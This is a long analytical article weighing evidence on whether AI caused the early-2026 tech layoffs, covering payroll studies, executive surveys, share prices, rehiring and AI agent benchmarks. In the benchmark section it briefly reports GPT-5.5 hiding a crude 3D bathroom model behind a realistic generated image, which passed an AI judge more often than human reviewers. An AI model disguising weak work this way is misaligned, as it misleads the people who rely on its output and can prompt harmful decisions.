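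More experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore reported no sign of widespread displacement.

The shortfall among young workers came from reduced hiring. The rate at which they quit or were dismissed has fallen since 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. The 19% figure therefore does not prove that AI caused the layoffs of early 2026, because it reflects young people who were not hired, while the layoffs hit people who already had jobs.

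Some of the evidence that AI caused the hiring shortfall comes from how people use it. The researchers used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to separate occupations in which users mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, and the link was weaker for older workers. Higher interest rates or a general slump in office work would not obviously produce that pattern.

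Pandemic overhiring doesn't explain the gap well either. The result barely changes when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations, so it cannot simply reflect the tech industry's hiring binge or the tax rule on research salaries. Young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points relative to those in the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by late 2022. A correction should have stopped there, but young workers in the most exposed jobs lost another 17 points.

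Education is a more serious problem. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 points to 9, and in a second sample it is no longer statistically significant. Which figure is right depends on why graduates are struggling. The adjustment removes part of AI's real effect if AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, but it corrects a distortion if the pandemic harmed graduates' schooling.

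The gap is also much smaller in other data. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, it was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP sample. The ADP sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the summary Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) wrote of their paper, adds that the discrepancy comes mostly from education, health care and public administration. It therefore matters less for conclusions about tech companies, but it is a good reason not to apply the 19% to young Americans in general. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also describe their results as descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused.

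### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the deterioration in jobs exposed to it, that deterioration should have begun after the tools arrived. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the probability that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. People in exposed jobs are normally much less likely to claim benefits than people in jobs such as construction. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. The probability for the most exposed groups then levelled off, although it should have kept rising as AI spread if AI were the cause.

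They found a similar pattern in millions of LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated from 2021 onward entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gap opened before ChatGPT's release. But after the release, graduates whose courses had covered more of the tasks language models can do found work faster than other graduates.

Frank and colleagues favor the explanation Andreessen gave, higher interest rates. The exposed groups lost their advantage as the federal funds rate rose. Exposure to AI seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's launch when the researchers left the rate out of their statistical model, but the effect was no longer significant when they included it.

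Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for interest rates, and their gap hardly changed. But the two teams adjusted differently, and neither method settles how much rates mattered. Frank and colleagues let exposed jobs respond to the national interest rate over time, so their estimate of the rate's effect can include the effects of anything else that began to hurt office workers in 2022 and lasted, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a measure of how sensitive each occupation had been to rate changes before 2020. That measure mostly reflects industries that make or build things, and may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies.

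The two results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest because they cover different people. Unemployment claims come from workers who have lost a job. Graduates who have never had one usually cannot claim benefits, so the records miss the group in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap. The records also miss people who lose a good job and take a worse one without claiming benefits.

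The dispute over timing has also narrowed. In February, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argued that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than the rest. Yet the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the research monthly, shows that with the broadest set of adjustments, the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024. The lab acknowledges that the earlier declines probably had other causes. Interest rates and the end of the boom could therefore explain most of the decline in 2022 and 2023, with AI adding to it later. The gap among young workers kept widening into mid-2026, long after the Federal Reserve had begun to lower rates.

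The unemployment records show an exception in a few states, including California and Washington, where unemployment risk for computer workers rose after ChatGPT's launch. Frank and colleagues concede that timing alone cannot rule out AI as a cause there. Many of the companies in this dispute are based in those two states. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research that found tentative signs of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California. But California's unemployment records have many gaps, and large tech employers in both states were cutting staff after the pandemic anyway.

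More recent unemployment figures give little support to the idea that AI has displaced workers broadly. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 evidence review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The figures run into 2026 and so overlap with the layoffs, but someone dismissed on March 31 with several months' severance might not have appeared in them yet.

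### What employers report

Sceptics often cite *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 90% of the executives reported no effect of AI on employment. In the US, 89% thought AI had not changed their own firm's headcount in the past three years. On average, the US executives estimated that it had lowered employment by 0.09%.

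The executives' answers are credible in some respects. Central banks helped to recruit them, the US and UK panels were unpaid, and their past forecasts of their own firms' hiring have been fairly accurate. But the 90% is a share of firms, so a company the size of Amazon counts no more than a small manufacturer, and larger firms in the UK expected bigger job losses from AI. The executives also responded between November 2025 and January 2026, before Block, Atlassian and Oracle announced their cuts. The survey therefore shows that AI had changed little at most companies by the start of the year, but not what a few large tech companies did in the following weeks.

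In the US, the same executives predicted that AI would reduce their firms' employment by 1.2% over the next three years, about 13 times the reduction they had seen so far. Executives who expect such reductions might cut jobs in anticipation, and these predictions came just before the first-quarter layoffs. However, most seem to have planned to hire less rather than lay people off. UK firms that expected reductions thought about two-thirds would come from hiring fewer people. Frank and colleagues also describe an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

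The Israeli survey is more useful for the period in dispute because it covers tech companies and the first half of 2026. It included 289 companies with about 130,000 employees. In its summary, the authority wrote that half of the companies planning layoffs in June reported a "substantial" effect of AI on those plans, up from 29% in December 2025. But that half combines the 17% that reported a significant effect with the 33% that reported some effect. In December, none reported a significant effect and 29% reported some.

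Those percentages also leave out companies that had no layoffs planned. Across all the tech companies in the survey, 7% said that AI had contributed to large layoffs or closed teams in the first half of the year, up from 5%, while 28% cited efficiency. The share that had reduced hiring because of AI rose faster, from 3% to 10%. The authority asked about layoffs first and AI afterwards, to avoid suggesting the answer. Companies also had less reason to exaggerate than in a press release, because a survey that pools hundreds of replies would not affect any one company's share price. However, "efficiency" may include savings from AI tools, and managers may misjudge why their company needed fewer people.

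Israeli software companies laid off 6.6% of their staff in those six months, while hardware companies laid off 1.1%. The authority linked the difference to AI, which has increased competition for software makers and raised demand for chips. Atlassian faced similar pressure, with AI threatening its product before taking over its employees' work. But layoffs were also heaviest at companies with 50 to 200 employees, many of them software companies with little cash to cope with exchange rates and rising labor costs.

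### Do companies that buy AI hire more?

SIEPR also cites a finding that employment at firms adopting enterprise AI grew by 10% in two years, probably the same result that the Jerusalem Post used against the displacement side. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), the source of the finding, matched payments to AI vendors with headcounts at 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens work for Ramp, which processes companies' card payments and bills, and Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from online profiles. Because firms that buy AI were already growing faster than firms that never do, the study compared each buyer with similar firms that bought AI later.

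The 10% applies only to the third of adopters that spent the most per employee. The other two-thirds showed no significant change.

| | Heavy spenders | Lighter spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average employees before adoption | 27 | 193 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $33.67 | $2.78 |
| Median growth in the year before adoption | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Change in headcount after adoption | +10.2% | No significant change |
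| Change in entry-level share of staff | +1.1 points | −0.5 points |

A typical heavy spender therefore had fewer than 30 employees and an AI bill of about $900 a month. Many such firms are probably start-ups that raise money, buy software and hire people at the same time, so AI may not have caused the hiring. Even compared with later adopters, the heavy spenders' headcount was already on a different path in three of the 11 pre-adoption months the researchers checked. The result is good evidence that heavy use of AI does not force a small company to shrink, but poor evidence about companies the size of Block or Oracle. A growing start-up may also take customers from an older company that then lays people off, and a study of each firm's own headcount would record only the start-up's growth.

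The lighter spenders are closer in size to established companies, and their entry-level share fell, though by only half a percentage point. This decline fits the ADP results better than the headline result does.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers companies closer in size to those that made the large cuts. The researchers used a language model to score how deeply each company in the S&P 500 stock index had adopted AI, based on what it wrote about AI in its annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Among technology firms, the deepest adopters had the most employees. In other industries, headcount was only weakly related to adoption.

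This does not mean that adopting AI made the technology firms grow. Large firms have more data, computing power and specialists, so they were likely to adopt it first, as the researchers suggest. They mention the layoffs at Oracle, Amazon, Dell, Block and Meta in the first quarter of 2026 and note that total headcounts "do not yet show large-scale contraction", but their data end in 2025 and so could not reflect those layoffs. They also write that the companies attributed almost all of these cuts mainly to AI-related restructuring, which is wrong for Amazon, whose cut was the second largest on their list.

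### Software jobs

Software developers are among the workers most exposed to AI and were prominent in the layoffs, so any displacement should be visible among them early. SIEPR reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, but more slowly than before. In Tunguz's figures, the number of US developers fell by 4.3% after 2022. The two sources may differ because they count different jobs as coding.

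The breakdown by age is more informative than total developer employment. In the ADP sample, updated in October 2026, employment since late 2022 has fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly among the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers. The pattern is similar for customer service representatives. If AI had made experienced programmers unnecessary across the industry, employment among older developers should be falling too. Many of the engineers who lost their jobs at Block, Oracle or Amazon must have been over 30, but other employers were adding more developers of that age than the large companies were dismissing.

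Job postings for developers are also recovering. In the year to July 2026, they grew faster than postings for other occupations, according to SIEPR, which cites the job site Indeed. However, developer postings had dropped markedly in 2022 and 2023, and growth is easier from a low base. Postings also don't always lead to hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which generative AI made postings easier to write, which led employers to post more jobs that they had less intention of filling.

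The newest payroll figures are in *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson's report for ADP. In July 2026, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 0.1% higher than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% higher in the least exposed. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs, it was 3% lower, the 34th monthly decline in a row. The declines began in October 2023, more than two years before AI became good enough to replace anyone, by Andreessen's account. Either much weaker tools were already discouraging employers from hiring beginners, or something other than AI started the decline.

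### Which data cover the first quarter of 2026

The studies that sceptics cite most often are also the ones whose data stop before most of the layoffs.

| Source | Data | Covers January to March 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | Yes |
| Israel Innovation Authority | Survey in June 2026 on the first half of the year | Yes |
| SIEPR, unemployment by exposure | US household survey into 2026 | Yes |
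| Kharazian and colleagues | AI spending and headcount to February 2026 | First two months |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executive survey, November 2025 to January 2026 | January at most |
| Frank and colleagues | Unemployment claims to October 2025 | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Annual reports and headcount to 2025 | No |

An older study is still useful because it shows what was happening before the layoffs. If AI had done little to employment by late 2025, large-scale replacement a few weeks later would have required a sudden change. That was possible, since coding tools were improving quickly that winter, but the payroll data for the following months show no such change. The gap among young workers widened steadily, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

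### Why total employment hardly moves

A large fall in junior hiring can leave total employment almost unchanged because young workers are a small share of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, so this group was about 4% of all workers in the sample. If their employment had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would have grown by about 6.9% instead of 6%.

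That 0.9% is still about ten times the reduction that US executives attributed to AI. AI may account for only part of the shortfall, or employers may have hired older workers in place of beginners, which would leave headcount the same. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs did grow by about 10%, as fast as employment of young people in the less exposed jobs. An executive whose company hired two experienced engineers instead of three graduates might also not attribute the missing job to AI, since nobody lost it.

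The tech layoffs are even smaller relative to the whole labor market. ADP runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. If all 37,638 of the cuts that RationalFX attributed to AI had fallen on those firms, they would have lost about 0.14% of their jobs, roughly what the ADP sample adds in an average month. AI could therefore have caused every one of these cuts without visibly changing total employment. The finding of no widespread displacement is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment, but it provides almost no evidence about why Oracle or Block laid people off.

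## What followed: share prices, returns on AI and rehiring

Events later in 2026 tested three of the sceptics' claims: that companies blamed AI because investors liked to hear it, that they cut jobs whether or not AI was working, and that the tools of early 2026 were too weak to replace anyone.

### Did investors reward companies for blaming AI?

In July 2026 the Financial Times examined how share prices moved after the past year's job-cut announcements. Companies that cited AI as a factor trailed the Nasdaq, a US stock index dominated by technology companies, by almost 10% over the next 30 trading days (about six weeks), according to the version in The Irish Times. Fewer than half of the announcements lifted the share price the next day. Companies that gave other reasons trailed the index by only about 4%, according to *Tech's Layoff Wave Is a Hiring Problem Wearing an AI Costume* (Flanagan,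 2026).

There is reason for some caution about the 4% figure. Flanagan, writing for SocialTalent, a company that works with recruiters, was summarizing the newspaper's work and wrongly dated Block's layoffs to May. Neither article gives the number of companies in the sample, so a few very bad cases could account for much of the gap.

Using the Nasdaq as the benchmark is a bigger problem, because many of the companies announcing layoffs were software makers, whose shares investors were already selling for fear of AI. Suppose software shares trailed the Nasdaq by 12% over 30 days and other companies' shares trailed it by 2%, whatever reason a company gave for its layoffs. If software makers were four-fifths of the companies that cited AI but only one-fifth of the rest, the first group would trail by 10% and the second by 4%. Those are the published figures, but in this example citing AI had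 no effect on share prices. A comparison with similar companies in the same industry would be more convincing.

Goldman Sachs had found that investors were reacting badly to some layoff announcements before the disputed layoffs began. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reported that the bank's analysts had linked recent announcements to earnings reports and share prices. Most of the recent increase came from companies that gave "benign" explanations, such as restructuring driven by automation. Investors used to welcome such announcements, but these companies' shares fell by an average of 2%. The analysts concluded that investors did not believe the explanations. The companies' capital expenditure, debt and interest costs had grown faster than at comparable companies in the same industries, and their profits had grown more slowly.

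Share prices may have fallen because investors did not believe that automation was behind the layoffs, or because they believed it but doubted that it would be profitable. The rising investment and debt also fit the funding explanation, in which companies borrow for data centers and cut payroll to help pay for them. Goldman's analysts treated the need to offset interest costs as a worrying motive hidden behind talk of automation, but where companies had borrowed to pay for AI, that motive was also related to AI.

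Of 23 S&P 500 companies that had linked layoffs to AI, 13 were trading below their announcement-day price on May 15, according to a count by the broadcaster CNBC reported in Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading* (2026). This is weak evidence that the layoffs hurt share prices. If each share were as likely to fall as to rise, 13 or more of the 23 would fall about a third of the time. The average loss of 25% covers only the 13 that fell, which is easy to miss in the headline of TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026). The share prices also reflect everything else that happened to each company after its announcement. Nike's shares, for example, were down about 35%, but they depend on much besides the company's use of AI.

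Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes businesses, and his colleagues analyzed hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over a longer period of five years. He wrote in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average share price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, although Block's shares jumped. Together with the other analyses, this is good evidence that blaming layoffs on AI didn't reliably raise share prices, but the evidence that investors punished companies for it is much weaker.

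But executives have to act on the reaction they expect from investors. Ma writes that managers expect both AI investment and job cuts to raise a company's value. The Irish Times quoted Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought many of the cuts were attempts to "impress" investors. When Atlassian and Oracle cut jobs in March, Block's jump was a recent and conspicuous success, and the Financial Times had not yet published its averages. The poor returns therefore weaken the claim that AI washing works, but executives may still have tried it.

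Some large employers avoided attributing their job cuts to AI. Microsoft cut 4,800 jobs in July, most of them in its Xbox games business, and its chief people officer, Amy Coleman, wrote that the roles "are not being replaced by AI", according to IET's *Microsoft insists AI isn't replacing workers*. Flanagan suggests that Microsoft and Amazon had noticed investors' scepticism. That cannot explain Amazon's first denial, which Jassy made in October 2025, about two months before Clifford reported Goldman's result. Coleman's denial also did not rule out that Microsoft cut jobs to help pay for AI. The company planned to spend roughly $190 billion in 2026 on data centers, hardware and energy, 61% more than the year before.

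### Layoffs whether or not the AI paid off

The second claim is based mainly on a survey of 350 executives by the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026). Their companies had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were already piloting or using AI agents, "intelligent automation" or autonomous technologies. About 80% reported workforce reductions. Companies that earned a high return on the technology had reduced staff at nearly the same rate as those with modest or negative results.

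If AI had already taken over people's work, job cuts should have been more common at companies where it performed well. A company whose AI customer service agent mishandles half its calls still needs people to answer them. The similar rates are therefore evidence against replacement as the main reason for the cuts. They are consistent with employers cutting jobs in anticipation, before they know whether AI will work. They are also consistent with employers cutting jobs to fund AI, because they need that money most urgently before AI has earned any.

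*56% of 2026 Layoffs Now Blame AI*, an article from the careers website The Interview Guys, overlooks both possibilities. It concludes that if layoffs happen whether or not AI delivers, "then the AI isn't the cause". But a company that cuts jobs to fund an investment in AI has cut them because of AI, even if the investment fails.

The similar rates are also weaker evidence against replacement than they seem, because the survey counts a company that cut 1% of its staff the same as one that cut half. Companies with good returns could have made much deeper cuts without changing the result. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, who thought the reductions looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". Cuts that small may have little in common with Block's.

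A poor return does not prove that the software failed to do the work, because a chatbot can take over the work of 50 clerks and still lose money if it costs more than their salaries. The technologies in Gartner's survey also included older tools, such as programs that follow fixed rules to handle routine office tasks. Every company surveyed used at least one of the technologies, so the survey cannot show how many large companies without them also cut staff. Some would have, since large companies often close offices or drop products.

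Gartner surveyed the executives in the third quarter of 2025, before Amazon's first round of cuts. Their answers may describe a practice that continued into 2026, but they cannot establish the cause of any layoff in the disputed quarter.

Another difficulty is that layoffs may themselves lower the return on AI. Ma found that in millions of reviews on the jobs site Glassdoor, employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews overall, and companies whose employees felt worse about AI tended to be less productive. He concludes that frightened employees get less out of the tools. If he is right, companies where AI worked well could have cut more jobs and then lost their advantage, and a survey taken afterwards would show similar reduction rates at all levels of return. But his evidence is a correlation, and employees of a badly run company may dislike everything about it,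 including AI.

Fortune also reports Ma's more direct evidence for the funding explanation. As companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more AI-related job cuts, and some began laying people off before they invested, to free up capital. Poitevin likewise thought that layoffs "may create budget room". Oracle's layoffs presumably helped its cash flow. Even so, Flanagan reported that the rating agency S&P lowered the company's credit rating in July to one notch above junk, citing weaker cash flow and uncertain returns on AI.

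The evidence that companies cut jobs in anticipation of AI is more anecdotal. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton business school thought many companies citing AI "hadn't done it, they're just hoping", according to The Interview Guys. A former Oracle strategist told the Financial Times that the company had pressed employees to use AI and was using them to train the system that would eventually replace them. She was in a legal dispute with Oracle, which did not respond to the newspaper. Her account doesn't show that the system could do her job when she lost it.

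### Rehiring and regret

By the summer, stories of employers regretting their AI layoffs were common. IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* (2026) named Klarna, IBM and Ford as examples of companies that had run into AI's limits.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the clearest case of a return to hiring, but it happened too early to be evidence about the layoffs of 2026. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had boasted that AI could replace human workers. In May 2025 he ended an AI-driven hiring freeze so that customers could always reach a person, Clifford reported. This shows that one employer had overestimated what customers would accept from AI. IBM's expansion of entry-level hiring is weaker evidence, because a company can hire beginners in one department without refilling the jobs it cut in another.

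Other claims about rehiring are forecasts. In April, RationalFX cited a forecast that employers would refill many of the jobs whose loss was attributed to AI. Gartner predicts that autonomous technology will create more jobs than it removes by 2028 or 2029. The Interview Guys, who sell a platform for job seekers, write that many companies regret their cuts and quietly rehire, but the only poll of hiring managers they cite, by Resume.org, asked about layoffs the managers expected.

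The hiring data in these accounts do not measure rehiring either. In July, job postings on Indeed were 2.8% lower than a year earlier in the US and 12.6% lower in the UK, according to The Irish Times. Those declines make a general wave of rehiring unlikely, but a few thousand refilled jobs at technology companies would not show up in a national total. Measuring rehiring properly would require matching each company's eliminated roles with its later hires, including contractors and employees in other countries.

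Even with a good measure of rehiring, quick rehiring would count against both sides' explanations. If a company refilled most of the jobs within a year, AI had probably not taken over the work for good. But the company had also needed those jobs, so its earlier overhiring would be a poor explanation for the cuts. Quick rehiring best fits a failed bet on AI, though it could also follow a cut made to fund AI, once the company had money again. Companies also rehire after ordinary layoffs, as Meta did in 2024 and 2025.

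### Were the tools good enough?

Sceptics who thought AI was too weak to replace anyone could point to the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. They include product designs, videos, floor plans and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent receives the client's instructions and files, and it succeeds only if human evaluators judge that its work is at least as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

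In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Evaluators judged almost half of all attempts to be of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

| Result published | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
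| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last two figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gave a slightly higher figure for July, 16.1%. The center also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, so an employer's choice of model could nearly double its success rate.

The 2.5% figure is badly outdated as an argument against layoffs made in late 2026. The cost of the work has changed too. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, so at a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result could cost up to $950, including the failed attempts. The professionals' work had cost $633 on average. With the same spending limit, a 40% success rate would lower the maximum to $375, but someone would still have to check the results and reject six in ten.

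Fable 5 came out after the first quarter, so its score of 15.8% cannot show that AI was doing people's jobs then. The best published score during the layoffs was about 4%, but Block's and WiseTech's tools could still have been useful. The test leaves out back-end programming, teamwork and work that requires talking to the client, which make up much of the work at a software company. It also gives no credit for partial work. An agent that finished nine-tenths of every project and left the rest to a person would score zero, yet it could allow an employer to manage with far fewer people.

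Other tests from the same months gave very different results. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three of them in mid-February, two weeks before Block's announcement. The top score was 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on a set of tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers, and 74% on OpenAI's GDPval, which consists mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. People on either side of the dispute could therefore have cited an accurate figure. Brand and Burnham thought that even very high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks came with clear instructions and few of the complications of real office work. They expected workers to spend more time delegating and checking, as programmers had already begun to do.

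The early Remote Labor Index scores may also have understated what the models could do. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software that professionals use. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize their work. Part of the rise to 15.8% probably came from these changes, which a company could also have made for its own agents. The original restrictions explain less of the low scores in early 2026, because the testers had already lengthened the time limit and added software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4%.

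An agent's work is also easy to overestimate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, and the judge accepted GPT-5.5's work on 17.9% of the projects, while people accepted only 6.3%. In one case GPT-5.5 had covered up a crude 3D model of a bathroom with a realistic picture from an image generator. A manager who saw only the picture might well conclude that the company needed fewer designers. Mistakes like this could lead companies to lay people off too early, in the sincere belief that AI can do their work.

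AI tools became good enough for different tasks at different times, rather than on the single date that Andreessen's argument about December 2025 suggests. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had mostly improved steadily across many tasks, with few sudden jumps. The paper used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI performed on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It included only tasks that language models could attempt, so the finding may not hold for floor plans or videos. But steady improvement fits the layoffs better than a single threshold does, because a company may have been able to automate some of its paperwork long before it could automate design.

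### Hodjat's forecast

In early April, Hodjat said real productivity gains were six months to a year away, which meant between October 2026 and April 2027. The tools improved quickly enough to make that plausible. The best score on the Remote Labor Index nearly quadrupled between February and the middle of 2026.

However, he was forecasting gains at companies, not test scores. He was probably too cautious about programming. Before he made the forecast, Meta and Block had reported that their engineers were producing 30% to 40% more, although these were the companies' own measurements.

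It is too early to tell whether Hodjat was right about other office work. Fortune reported in August that about 90% of executives had seen no productivity gain from AI, but the figure appears to come from the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which ended in January, before Hodjat spoke. A repeat of the survey in spring 2027 would be a fairer test, particularly if it separated programming from other work.
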